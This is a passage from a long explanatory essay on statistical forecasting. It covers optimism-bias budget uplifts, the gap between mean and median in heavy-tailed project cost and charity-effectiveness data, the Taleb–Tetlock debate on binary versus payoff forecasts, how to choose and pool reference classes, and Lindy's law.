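A road with an estimated cost of £100 million would therefore need a budget of £132 million to have an 80% chance of staying within it. Reducing the risk of an overrun from 20% to 10% would take £145 million.

The first recorded use was a review of Edinburgh's planned Tram Line 2 in October 2004. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts and got £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup thought even these figures were probably low, because the department had designed its uplifts for projects at the point of approval and this one was at an earlier stage.

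Flyvbjerg recommends the 80th or 90th percentile for a stand-alone project that has no access to further money, and the 50th for an investor with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. The first recommendation makes sense, but the second works only if the median and the mean are close. Suppose a government builds 100 bridges, each with an estimated cost of £10 million. With the 23% uplift it would set aside £1.23 billion, but with an average overrun of 34% it should expect to spend £1.34 billion. A large portfolio makes the total easier to predict, but its average overrun will be close to the population mean, which is usually above the median when the population is skewed to the right.

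In a very skewed population, even the 80th percentile can be too low for budgeting a portfolio, because the mean can be higher still. For a lognormal, this happens when σ is above about 1.7. In the larger set of IT projects from the previous section, only 18% cost more than 1.5 times their estimate, so an uplift of less than 50% would have been enough for 80% of the projects, but the average overrun was 73%. An organisation that budgeted every project at the 80th percentile would therefore expect to overspend in total, assuming its projects were of similar size.

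This also explains how planners can estimate typical costs well and still run far over budget. Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* concludes that traditional methods have estimated the median or most likely outcome accurately, yet projects that used them have had large overruns. The IT projects in the 2022 study show the same pattern, with the median on budget and the mean well over it.

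Later British guidance makes more use of the mean. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) told planners who assess risks one by one to use the expected value, which is the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes. It suggested both the mean and the 80th percentile for setting contingency funds. Its uplifts also varied by planning stage. The uplift for a road fell from 46% at the first business case to 23% at the second and 20% at the last, because estimates usually improve as the design becomes more definite. The department's *TAG* optimism bias workbook contains the full curves, so planners can look up whichever percentile they need.

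A generous budget can also raise spending, since contractors and managers may spend a reserve simply because it is there. Flyvbjerg recommends combining the uplifts with tight contracts and incentives to control costs. Another option is to keep the money above the median in a central fund that projects can draw on only when they need it. The fund should still be large enough to cover the mean.

### The value of a random pick

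The gap between the mean and the median also affects how much people can gain by choosing carefully. In 2013, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the best of about 100 health programmes in poor countries appeared to do roughly 50 times as much good per dollar as the median one. In *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?*, published by 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd collects similar data from other fields and argues that the median is often the wrong comparison.

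If we know that someone supports a programme near the median, we can fairly compare the median with the best programmes. But if we know nothing about their choice, Todd thinks we should treat it as a random pick. The expected effectiveness of a random pick is the mean, which a few very effective programmes raise well above the median. In Ord's data, the median programme prevented the loss of 5 years of healthy life per $1,000, and the mean was 23. The top 2.5% averaged 250, about 50 times the median but only 11 times the mean.

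The next table compares the gap between the mean and the median in five of Todd's data sets with the gap in a lognormal with the same σ. Todd reports the spread in base-10 logarithms, so we multiply it by 2.3 to get σ. The US and climate figures leave out programmes with negative effects.

| Programmes | σ | Mean divided by median | The same ratio in a lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries | 2.2 | 4.6 | 11.5 |
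| Public health in the UK | 2.6 | 8 | 30 |
| US social policy | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Climate policy | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Education in the UK | 1.2 | 1.04 | 1.9 |

The mean is at least twice the median in four of the five sets, so Todd's distinction matters in most of them. But the formula e^(σ²/2) greatly overestimates the ratio of mean to median for the two health data sets. Those sets may be too small to contain the rare programmes that would raise the mean. Programmes with almost no effect may also account for part of σ, since they spread out the logarithms but hardly change the mean. Calculating the mean directly is safer than inferring it from σ.

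Todd's argument is about the average result of many picks. When σ is 2, a single pick from a lognormal has an 84% chance of falling below the mean, so the median better describes what one donor will probably get. The mean describes the combined result per dollar of a thousand donors who each pick at random.

Donors who already support the best programmes have no reason to switch, so the gain from good advice also depends on what the other donors support. In the same lognormal, the lowest 90% of programmes have an average effectiveness of only about a quarter of the overall mean. For donors to those programmes, the proportional gain from switching to the best programmes is about four times as large as a comparison with the mean suggests.

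Todd acknowledges that donors don't pick programmes at random. The argument still works if their reasons for choosing are unrelated to effectiveness and every programme on the list is equally likely to be picked. Real programmes receive very different amounts of money, so Todd would ideally weight each one by its funding. If the most effective programmes already receive the most money, the list's unweighted mean understates how much good the average dollar does. If a field has a heavy tail of harmful programmes, the mean can be below the median.

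Errors in the estimates widen the gap between the mean and the median. If each estimate is the true value multiplied by an independent lognormal error, the variances of the logarithms add. A measured σ of 2 could therefore come from true values with a σ of 1.41 and errors with the same σ. If the errors have a median of 1, the true mean would be 2.7 times the median rather than 7.4. Such errors can be large. In Ord's data, insecticide-treated bednets were estimated to save 90 years of healthy life per $1,000. Using 2022 figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, Todd calculates about 6 years, and attributes most of the fall to errors in the original estimate.

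### When the mean is a poor guide

Some populations have no finite mean. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argue against single-number forecasts of quantities such as pandemic death tolls, for which they cite an estimated tail index below 1. They consider quantities with an index of 1 or less impossible to forecast, and recommend treating those with an index of up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice because the average settles too slowly. They calculate that, for an index of about 1.13, an average of 10¹⁴ observations is only as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. Cirillo repeats the 2.5 threshold in his section of the review *Forecasting* (2020).

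This is a good argument against relying on a precise mean, but not for using the median instead. The Pareto distribution with an index of 1.3 from the previous section has a mean of 4.33 and a median of 1.7, and samples of 20 that contained no extreme cases averaged about 2.6. An estimate of a total based on 2.6 would be too low, and one based on 1.7 would be lower still. The threshold of 2.5 is also very strict, since it would rule out forecasting the average delay of IT projects, whose estimated index was 2.3.

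An infinite mean often matters less to a decision-maker whose own losses are capped. In the earlier population of projects, with a median of 3.5 months and an infinite mean, an organisation that abandons every project that reaches 60 months spends an average of 7.9 months per project. If it waits until 600 months, the average rises only to 12. A firm with limited liability or a capped insurance policy can calculate a finite expected loss in the same way. Other people bear the rest of the loss, so a government that has to consider everyone can't use this method.

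A finite and well-estimated mean can still be irrelevant to a single choice, such as whether to live entirely on the income from one novel. A few bestsellers may account for most of the mean income, but the writer has only one chance and can't share in other people's successes. Suppose the writer values every doubling of income equally and incomes from novels are lognormal. The writer should then be indifferent between a random draw and the median income for certain, however large σ is, because the average of the logarithms is the logarithm of the median. A publisher with hundreds of novels can spread the risk across them and should give the mean much more weight.

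The mean is a good guide to repeated bets only if their results add rather than multiply. Suppose a bet has equal chances of raising a person's savings by 50% and cutting them by 40%. The average gain is 5%, but one win and one loss leave 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of the original savings. A person who stakes everything each time will therefore almost certainly end up with very little. The average across all gamblers keeps growing only because a shrinking share of them win far more often than they lose.

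### Forecasting events and forecasting payoffs

A forecaster can avoid the problems of the mean by asking a yes-or-no question instead, such as whether a project will take more than a year. Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, thinks this usually discards what matters most. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020), he argues that skill at predicting whether events will happen doesn't carry over to decisions that depend on the size of the outcome.

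In one of Taleb's examples, a fund's daily gain is 1 minus the square of that day's price movement in standard deviations. The fund predicts that the average movement will be less than 1. In one week, the price moves by 1 on five days and stays still on two, and the fund gains 2. In another week, the price stays still for six days and then moves by 5, and the fund loses 18. The average movement is 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction is correct both times.

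A common shortcut estimates the expected loss from a disaster by multiplying the smallest loss that counts as a disaster by the probability of exceeding it. This works fairly well in a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If 1% of cases exceed the threshold, they contribute about 15% more to the mean than the shortcut's estimate. In a power law with tail index a, the cases above any threshold in the tail contribute a/(a − 1) times the estimate, which is more than four times when a is 1.3.

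The probability and the payoff can move in opposite directions. If σ rises from 0.5 to 2 in a lognormal population while the mean stays fixed, the share of cases above the mean falls from 40% to 16%, but their share of the total rises from 60% to 84%. A venture capitalist might therefore prefer the riskier of two investments even though it is less likely to succeed.

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock warned that yes-or-no forecasts are a poor match for most real risks. But Tetlock also ran a research programme on "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In their 2020 paper, Taleb and colleagues called the use of such tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

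Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the programme aimed to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, not to estimate the tails of distributions. The organisers chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, because governments can't prepare fully for every imaginable disaster and have to judge which ones are probable enough to deserve the money. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

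They also concede that they expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly this happens. For extreme risks, they agree that forecasters should give whole distributions and that the scoring should heavily penalise anyone who dismisses a very unlikely event that then occurs.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, deny that the approaches are complementary. They argue that skill at predicting whether a quantity will pass a threshold gives no information about the expected payoff beyond it. They also doubt that small improvements in probability estimates help anyone, and ask what a military planner would do differently if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%.

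Taleb and colleagues' first claim is too strong. The expected loss from a pandemic is the probability of one multiplied by the average loss if one happens. If the probability rises from 1% to 10% and the average loss is finite and stays the same, the expected loss becomes ten times as large. But they are right that the severity can't be inferred from the probability alone, and that it may be much more uncertain than the probability.

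The formula in their paper suggests a way to connect the two kinds of forecast. For a quantity that can't be negative, the mean equals the area under the curve that gives the probability of exceeding each possible value. Someone who could answer the yes-or-no question accurately at every threshold would therefore also know the expected payoff. But much of the area can lie where the probabilities are very small. In the Pareto distribution with an index of 1.3, 45% of the mean comes from thresholds that fewer than 10% of cases exceed. Tetlock's tournaments mostly avoided questions about events that unlikely, so their results provide little evidence about how well people can forecast that part of the distribution.

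## Subdividing the population

A forecaster who has chosen a population can usually divide it further. IT projects, for example, include payroll systems and warehouse systems, and warehouse systems vary greatly in size. A subgroup that resembles the new case more closely can give a much better prior, but it has fewer cases, and extreme cases are the first to become scarce.

### How a split narrows the prior

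Suppose half the projects in a population are simple and half are complex, and durations are lognormal within each subgroup. The simple projects have a log-mean of 0, so their median is e⁰ = 1 month. The complex projects have a log-mean of 2, so their median is e² ≈ 7.4 months. Both subgroups have a log-standard deviation of 0.8.

Under the *law of total variance*, the variance of the whole population equals the average variance within the two subgroups plus the variance of the subgroup means. This is because each case's difference from the overall mean is its difference from its subgroup's mean plus that mean's difference from the overall mean. Squaring this sum also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because the differences above and below each subgroup's mean cancel out.

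Here the variance within each subgroup is 0.8² = 0.64. The log-means of 0 and 2 each lie 1 away from the overall log-mean, so their variance is 1. The total variance is 1.64, so the pooled log-standard deviation is √1.64 ≈ 1.28.

| | Simple | Complex | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-standard deviation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| Median (months) | 1.0 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Quartiles (months) | 0.6 and 1.7 | 4.3 and 12.7 | 1.0 and 7.5 |
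| Mean (months) | 1.4 | 10.2 | 5.8 |

The pooled median of 2.7 months is a poor forecast for either kind of project. About 89% of simple projects take less time than that, and about 89% of complex ones take more. Within each kind, the upper quartile is about 3 times the lower quartile, compared with 7.6 times in the pooled population.

We use logarithms because a few extreme cases can dominate the variance of the durations themselves.

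Splitting a population narrows the prior much only if the subgroups are far apart compared with the spread inside them. For two equal subgroups whose log-means differ by d, the difference adds d²/4 to the pooled log-variance. If the complex projects had a median only 65% higher than the simple ones, d would be 0.5 and the pooled log-standard deviation would be 0.84. Learning the project's type would reduce it only to 0.80, though the forecaster should still adjust the median.

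A split can also make a large difference to only a few cases. If only 10% of the projects were complex, the pooled log-standard deviation would be 1.0 and the pooled median 1.1 months. The split would hardly change most forecasts, but using the pooled median for a complex project would give a forecast that was too low by a factor of more than six.

### Tails that disappear and tails that survive

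Pooling subgroups can make the tail look heavier than it is in any of them. A forecaster who fitted a single lognormal to the pooled population above would estimate a 0.24% chance that a project takes more than 100 months. The true figure is 0.03%, nearly all of it from complex projects. Even if durations in every subgroup are exponential, and so not heavy-tailed, the whole population can have a power-law tail. This happens if the subgroups' completion rates follow a gamma distribution, because a few subgroups then have very long average durations.

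Conversely, a split can separate a low-risk subgroup from a high-risk one even when both have the same median, so a forecaster who compared only medians would see no reason to make it. Suppose two lognormal subgroups of equal size both have a median of 1, but one has a log-standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 1.5. Their log-means are identical, so by the law of total variance the split explains none of the variance in the logs. But their means are 1.1 and 3.1, and the chance of a case more than 20 times the median is about one in a billion in the first subgroup and 2.3% in the second.

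To check whether the subgroups still have heavy tails, a forecaster can list the largest 1% or 5% of all cases and count how many come from each subgroup. If nearly all of them come from one subgroup, the split may have isolated the tail there. If each subgroup contributes roughly in proportion to its size, the tail probably remains in all of them. The forecaster can then repeat the earlier checks for a heavy tail within each subgroup. Subgroups with the same tail index produce parallel lines on the plot with logarithmic axes.

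### IT projects by type

Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected 4,677 cost ratios, which show how misleading subgroup means can be. The researchers divided the projects into enterprise resource planning (software that runs a company's core operations), human resources, management information, supply chain and "other".

| Type | Projects | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Largest ratio | Amount the largest adds to the mean |
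|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource planning | 1,612 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 80 | 0.05 |
| Human resources | 459 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38 | 0.08 |
| Management information | 216 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 80 | 0.37 |
| Supply chain | 684 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 280 | 0.41 |
| Other | 1,706 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 240 | 0.14 |

The medians are almost the same, but the average overrun is 30% for resource planning and 120% for supply chain. This difference is weak evidence that supply-chain systems need much larger budgets, because a single project, the workflow system with a budget of $1,500, adds 0.41 to the supply-chain mean of 2.2 times budget. Without it, the mean falls to 1.8, the same as for management information. If the researchers had classified that project as management information, the mean for that type would have been about 3.1, the highest in the table.

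Chance could easily produce differences this large. If every type had the tail fitted to the whole population, with an index of 1.3, the median for the largest ratio would be about 140 in a group the size of resource planning, 70 for supply chain and 30 for management information. Some of the actual maximums are above these medians and some are below. The least likely is the 280 in supply chain, and a group of that size would have about an 11% chance of containing a ratio at least that large.

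Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant differences between the tails of the five types (every p-value was above 0.09), just as they had found none between small and large budgets. This is weaker evidence of similar tails for the smaller types, because they have few projects in the tail. A proportional share for management information would be only about 23 projects, too few to distinguish an index of 1.3 from one of 1.8. The maximums are more persuasive, since every type includes a project that cost at least 38 times its estimate.

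The Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks, did find a difference between resource planning and each of the other types (p < 0.001). The researchers warn that heavy tails make such tests unreliable. Heavy tails are a good reason to distrust a t-test, which compares means, but a rank-based test counts a ratio of 280 simply as the largest value. Resource-planning projects probably cost slightly less relative to their estimates than other IT projects, as the medians also suggest. The difference helps in forecasting a typical project but helps little in forecasting the worst ones.

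A sensible forecast for a supply-chain system would therefore take its median from supply-chain projects and its tail from IT projects in general. For example, the forecaster could use the supply-chain records for ratios up to 2.0 and, for higher ratios, the tail fitted to all 4,677 projects.

*Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* similarly recommends that planners first pool the projects and then test whether the subtypes have different risks. According to the report, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for a robust reference class. That may be enough to estimate a median, but a class of 25 IT projects has an 88% chance of containing none that cost more than 20 times its estimate. The report also calculates its means only from cases between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which makes the means more stable but removes the tail. Its average overrun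 for 5,303 IT projects is 42%, compared with the 73% that Flyvbjerg's team later found in 5,360.

### Reichenbach's rule and its limits

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics is still the usual starting point. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, illustrates it with an Austrian man called Roland. If 27.3% of Austrian men smoke, the probability that Roland smokes is 27.3%. If we then learn that he is 32, and that 35.7% of Austrian men aged 32 smoke, the probability rises to 35.7%.

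The difficulty comes when the figure for the narrower class is vague. Suppose we know only that between 20% and 50% of Austrian men aged 32 smoke. This class is more relevant to Roland than the wider one, but its figure is less precise.

We can't solve this by always choosing the narrowest class, because every individual belongs to a class with only one member, as Thorn points out in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. The frequency of smoking in the class that contains only Roland is either 0 or 1, and we don't know which. If vague information about a narrow class always overrode precise information about a wide one, we could never use a base rate.

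The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested a different stopping point, a class so uniform that no further division would change the frequency. Roth and Tolbert object that nobody could confirm from finite data that a class is this uniform, because there are too many possible divisions to check.

Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed two rules for choosing between a wide class and a narrower class inside it. If the possible range for the narrow class contains the range for the wide class, the forecaster uses the wide class, because it is more precise. If neither range contains the other, the forecaster uses the narrow class. Under the first rule, Roland's probability of smoking is 27.3%, the figure for the wide class, because it lies within the narrow class's range of 20% to 50%.

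Wallmann shows that a tiny change in the data can greatly change the answer under these rules. If the frequency is exactly 20% in the wide class and between 20% and 60% in the narrow one, the answer is 20%. If the wide class's frequency falls to 19%, it lies outside the narrow class's range, so the answer becomes "between 20% and 60%".

Kyburg and Teng's rules also ignore where the wide class's figure falls within the narrow class's range. In an example that Wallmann takes from Stone, a company orders 51% red balls for its urns, while its Taiwan division orders somewhere between 1% and 52%. For a ball drawn from a Taiwanese urn, the rules give a 51% chance of red, which makes red the better bet, even though nearly every possible figure for Taiwan is below 50%.

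Thorn has proposed averaging the possible frequencies in the narrow class, weighting each by how many subsets of the wide class, of the same size as the narrow one, have that frequency. Suppose 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers, and either 20% or 30% of its ten-person command unit are. The two possibilities get similar weights, so the probability that a member of the unit is a non-commissioned officer is about 25%. If the possibilities are instead 20% and 70%, 20% gets about 156 times as much weight, and the probability is 20.3%.

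Favouring the figure closer to the company's 25% is reasonable, but 156 to 1 is far too strong. Wallmann traces the problem to using arbitrary subsets, almost all of which closely resemble the whole. If 25% of 1,000 people have some property, 95% of all possible groups of 100 have a rate between 17% and 33%. But forecasters choose subgroups by age, education or income because they think these affect smoking, and smoking rates do differ a lot between such groups.

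Wallmann therefore recommends starting with the spread of frequencies across the subgroups people actually use, and then updating on a sample from the narrow class. The earlier method of adding v imaginary cases from a wider class is a simple way to do this. Suppose v is 20, which means smoking rates in the relevant subgroups typically differ from the overall rate by about 10 percentage points. If 8 of 16 sampled men aged 32 smoke, the estimate is (20 × 0.273 + 8)/36, or 37%. If 80 of 160 smoke, it is 47%. The wide class loses influence as the narrow sample grows, so the forecaster never has to switch abruptly between classes. Wallmann leaves open how to measure the spread across subgroups, which determines v.

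### Many forecasts at once

An organisation that makes thousands of forecasts can also use their results to find which subgroups it needs. Roth and Tolbert describe a correction procedure that treats the cases on which two models disagree as a new subgroup. Suppose a model's forecasts are 20 percentage points too low, on average, for a subgroup that makes up 10% of cases. Adding 20 points to each of those forecasts lowers the average squared error by 0.2² = 0.04 within the subgroup and by 0.004 across all cases. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the organisation can make only a limited number of corrections of this size.

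Roth and Tolbert give an example with two models that each start with a squared error of at most 0.1. To be 95% confident that the corrected models agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, an organisation would need about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 records. The calculation leaves out constant factors, so these figures indicate only the scale. The number of records doesn't depend on how many features the models use. When the organisation chooses the subgroups in advance, the requirement grows slowly with the number of subgroups and much faster as the smallest one becomes rarer.

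This is good news for a hospital or an insurer, but 34,000 records is about three times as many as the 11,011 projects in Flyvbjerg's collection. The argument also relies on squared error lying between 0 and 1, as it does for a yes-or-no outcome. A cost ratio has no upper limit, so one project with a ratio of 280 can outweigh thousands of small corrections. An organisation with enough records could still use the method for questions such as whether a project will cost more than twice its estimate.

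### Partial pooling

For a quantity, a forecaster can combine a subgroup with the wider class by partial pooling. The estimate of the subgroup's log-mean is

w × (the subgroup's own average) + (1 − w) × (the wider class's average), where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²).

Here n is the number of cases in the subgroup, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms within subgroups, and τ is the standard deviation of the true log-means between subgroups. The subgroup's true log-mean can be estimated by the average logarithm of its n cases, which has an error variance of σ²/n, or by the wider class's average, which has an error variance of τ². Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives the formula.

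With 8 cases, σ = 1.5 and τ = 0.5, the ratio σ²/τ² is 9 and the subgroup's weight is 8/17, or 0.47. The next table gives the weight for other values, with σ still at 1.5.

| Cases in the subgroup | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Suppose the median project in the wider class takes 10 months, and the 8 projects in the subgroup have a geometric mean of 25 months. With a weight of 0.47 on the subgroup, its estimated median is 10 × 2.5^0.47, or about 15 months.

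The forecast for a new project in the subgroup must include the spread within the subgroup and the remaining uncertainty about its log-mean, which has a variance of (1 − w)τ². The total variance is 2.25 + 0.13 = 2.38, so the log-standard deviation is 1.54, compared with 1.58 before the split. Splitting the population changes the median by about half but hardly narrows the prior, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from differences between projects of the same kind.

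Forecasters can estimate τ² by calculating the variance of the subgroup averages and subtracting the part that sampling error explains. For example, if the averages of several 8-case subgroups have a variance of 0.5, sampling error accounts for 2.25/8 = 0.28. That leaves 0.22, so τ is about 0.47. If nothing is left, the data give no reason to use different medians. With only three or four subgroups, this estimate is very rough, so it is worth trying several values of τ.

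The British figures for bridges and tunnels in the 2020 transport report are a good candidate for partial pooling. The median overrun was 51% for six UK projects and 20% for all 117 projects worldwide. If we treat the cost ratios as lognormal, the worldwide median and 80th percentile imply a σ of about 0.36. If we also assume τ is 0.1, so that costs relative to estimates typically differ by about 10% from country to country, the six projects get a weight of 0.32 and the estimated median overrun for a new UK bridge is 29%.

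Partial pooling works much less well on raw means when the tail is heavy. The standard deviation of the IT cost ratios is 8.5. If the true means of different project types typically differed by 0.3, the 684 supply-chain projects would get a weight of only 0.46, about the same as the 8 cases above. If the true variance is infinite, as the fitted tail implies, a sample standard deviation is not reliable enough to use in the formula. It is better to pool the logarithms of the ratios and estimate the tail separately.

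### Weighting by similarity

Forecasters who use a subgroup treat every case as either relevant or irrelevant. They can instead keep the whole population and give more weight to the cases that most resemble the new one. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews several versions of this approach. In similarity-based forecasting, which Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer proposed in 2012, experts judge how similar each past case is to the new one. A newer method, weighted reference class forecasting, derives the weights from data. In the first study of this method, it produced more certain and more conservative estimates, but Cantarelli and colleagues caution that few researchers have tested it.

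Weighting reduces the information in a sample, much as splitting does. Suppose a forecaster gives two of the ten projects from the earlier example a weight of 1 and the other eight a weight of 0.1. Statisticians calculate the effective number of cases by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. Here that is 2.8²/2.08, or about 3.8 cases.

In a heavy-tailed population, the weight of the largest case can determine the forecast. The 60-month project has a 3.6% probability and adds about 2 months to the mean if it is one of the eight, but it has a 36% probability and adds 21 months if it is one of the two. A forecaster who judges similarity after seeing the outcomes can therefore get almost any mean they like.

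Some methods go further and exclude dissimilar projects altogether. Cantarelli and colleagues describe one by Zarghami that removes outliers based on how much past projects differ from the new one in cost, duration and scope. This is reasonable only if the comparison uses *planned* cost and duration, because using the final figures would exclude the projects that far overran their plans.

Partial pooling has an advantage over similarity weights when a population divides naturally into groups, because the data determine how much the groups influence one another. Similarity weights are more convenient for continuous features such as budget, where any boundary between "small" and "large" would be arbitrary. Neither method can recover the tail of a distribution if the records contain no cases from it.

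### Studies of narrower classes

A few studies have tested how much narrowing helps in practice. In *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam report preliminary results from interviews with 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy. The managers ranked the properties that make projects similar, such as industry or size. The researchers then used the six best properties to form reference classes from 52 real projects, and corrected each project's original estimates using its class. The table gives the average improvement in accuracy, in percentage points.

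| Properties that define the class | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

Accuracy improved up to five properties and then fell slightly at six. The general rise suggests that similarity improves forecasts, but the peak at five is much less certain. Even if each property had only two possible values, five properties would define 32 possible classes for 52 projects, which means many classes must have been tiny or empty. The drop from five to six is also small enough to be chance. The full article, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), concludes that more properties improve accuracy but that the smaller classes make the results less reliable.

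Servranckx and colleagues also warn that a manager who chooses the properties for their own project may bring back the inside view. Asking 76 managers for a general ranking reduces this risk because none of them is choosing a class for a particular forecast.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with traditional methods. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, the comparison used data from one construction project and four nested reference classes, ranging from construction projects in general to office finishing works. Reference class forecasting did better than the alternatives, but only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. This supports using a fairly narrow class, although a single project can't show how narrow the class should be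 in general.

Both studies measured how close forecasts came to the outcomes of ordinary projects. A narrow class can do well on that measure even if it contains no extreme cases. For example, a supply-chain class that left out the project with a ratio of 280 would have given better forecasts for most of the other 683 projects. Neither study therefore shows that narrow classes are safe for estimating a tail.

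### Splitting until the answer pleases

Any split of the ten projects into two groups of five produces a large difference in average duration, even a split by the first letter of the manager's surname. The group with the 60-month project has a mean of at least 13.6 months, and the other has a mean of at most 6.4. The feature used to split them therefore seems to more than double the average duration. A forecaster who wants a low figure only has to find a feature that puts the new project in the group without the 60-month project.

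An analyst can also split the population in many ways. With ten yes-or-no features, a class can require, exclude or ignore each one, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible classes. Most would contain few cases or none, but an analyst could find one to support almost any forecast.

As with rival classes, the simplest protection is to write down each intended split, and the reason for it, before looking at the outcomes. The reason should be a plausible cause of longer or more expensive projects, and it should apply in both directions. Someone who excludes large projects from the class because the new one is small should also be willing to exclude small projects when the new one is large. Gould's experimental treatment was a legitimate reason to expect longer survival than the old records implied, because he could tell that it set him apart from earlier patients without knowing how long anyone had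 lived.

A forecaster with enough records can also test a split on cases that were not used to choose it. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) builds a separate class of similar firms for each company and rates the classes by how closely the forecast distributions match the actual ones. This is a better standard than whether the forecast looks reasonable for the company. The test should score the whole distribution, because a test of medians alone would have barely distinguished the five types of IT project. If removing one extreme case reverses the result, the forecaster should treat the test as inconclusive and use partial pooling.

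Forecasters need the most evidence when they treat a subgroup as free of the population's heavy tail. The tail fitted to IT projects implies that about 0.5% of them cost more than 20 times their estimate. To be 95% confident that a subgroup has a lower rate, a forecaster would need about 565 projects from it with no such overrun. Until then, the forecaster should apply the wider population's tail to the subgroup, even if the subgroup's own records look safe.

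The forecaster should also report the figures for both the whole population and the chosen subgroup, and say how many splits they tried. If 20% of all projects take more than a year but only 5% of the chosen subgroup do, a reader will want to know whether the forecaster planned that split in advance or found it after trying eleven others.

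## Updating on the first fact about the case

A forecaster eventually learns something about the case itself, such as a rough measurement of the unknown quantity or the fact that a project has already run for six months without finishing. The same fact can change a forecast a lot or hardly at all, depending on the shape of the prior.

### A project that is still running

Suppose the eleventh project has been running for 6 months and we know nothing else about it. This rules out the shorter durations but gives us no reason to change the relative chances of the longer ones, so we can cross out the past projects that finished within 6 months. Only the 14-month and 60-month projects remain, and their mean is 37 months. The expected time remaining is therefore 31 months, up from 10 when the project began.

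Two cases are too few to rely on, so fitting a distribution is better. Under an exponential prior, the chance that a project lasts more than t months is e^(−kt). If it has already lasted t months, the chance that it lasts more than s further months is e^(−k(t+s)) / e^(−kt) = e^(−ks). The t cancels, so the expected time remaining doesn't depend on how long the project has already lasted.

Under a Pareto prior with tail index a, the chance that a project lasting more than t months will last more than x is (t/x)^a. The updated distribution is also Pareto, with t as its minimum. The median total duration is 2^(1/a) × t and the mean is at/(a − 1), or 1.7t and 4.3t for the index of 1.3 used earlier. For a project that has run for a year, one forecaster could give the median of 20 months and another the mean of 52, and both would be summarising the same distribution correctly.

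The next table compares three priors with a median of 3.5 months. It gives the median time remaining, with the mean in brackets.

| Months so far | Exponential | Lognormal (σ = 1) | Pareto (a = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.5 (5) | 3.4 (6) | 2.5 (12) |
| 14 | 3.5 (5) | 5.8 (10) | 9.9 (47) |
| 60 | 3.5 (5) | 14 (24) | 42 (200) |

The three medians are similar for a project that has run for 3.5 months, but after 60 months the median under the Pareto prior is twelve times the median under the exponential.

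Uncertainty about the tail index affects the mean much more than the median. The plausible range of the index for IT cost overruns was 0.95 to 1.75. If a project has already cost more than twice its estimate, its median final cost is between 1.5 and 2.1 times its cost so far. The mean is at least 2.3 times the cost so far and may be infinite.

### Lindy's law

*Lindy's law*, or the Lindy effect, is the idea that things with a longer past tend to have a longer future. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about predicting comedians' careers, set in Lindy's Deli. In Taleb's version, a book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty.

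*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) points out that "expected time remaining equals age" has two incompatible meanings. If the *mean* time remaining always equals the age, durations must follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 2. If the *median* time remaining always equals the age, the index must be 1, and the mean is infinite. With an index of 1.3, the median time remaining is 0.7 times the age and the mean is 3.3 times the age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024) notes that a rule based on the median works for any index, but a rule based on the mean works only if the index is above 1.

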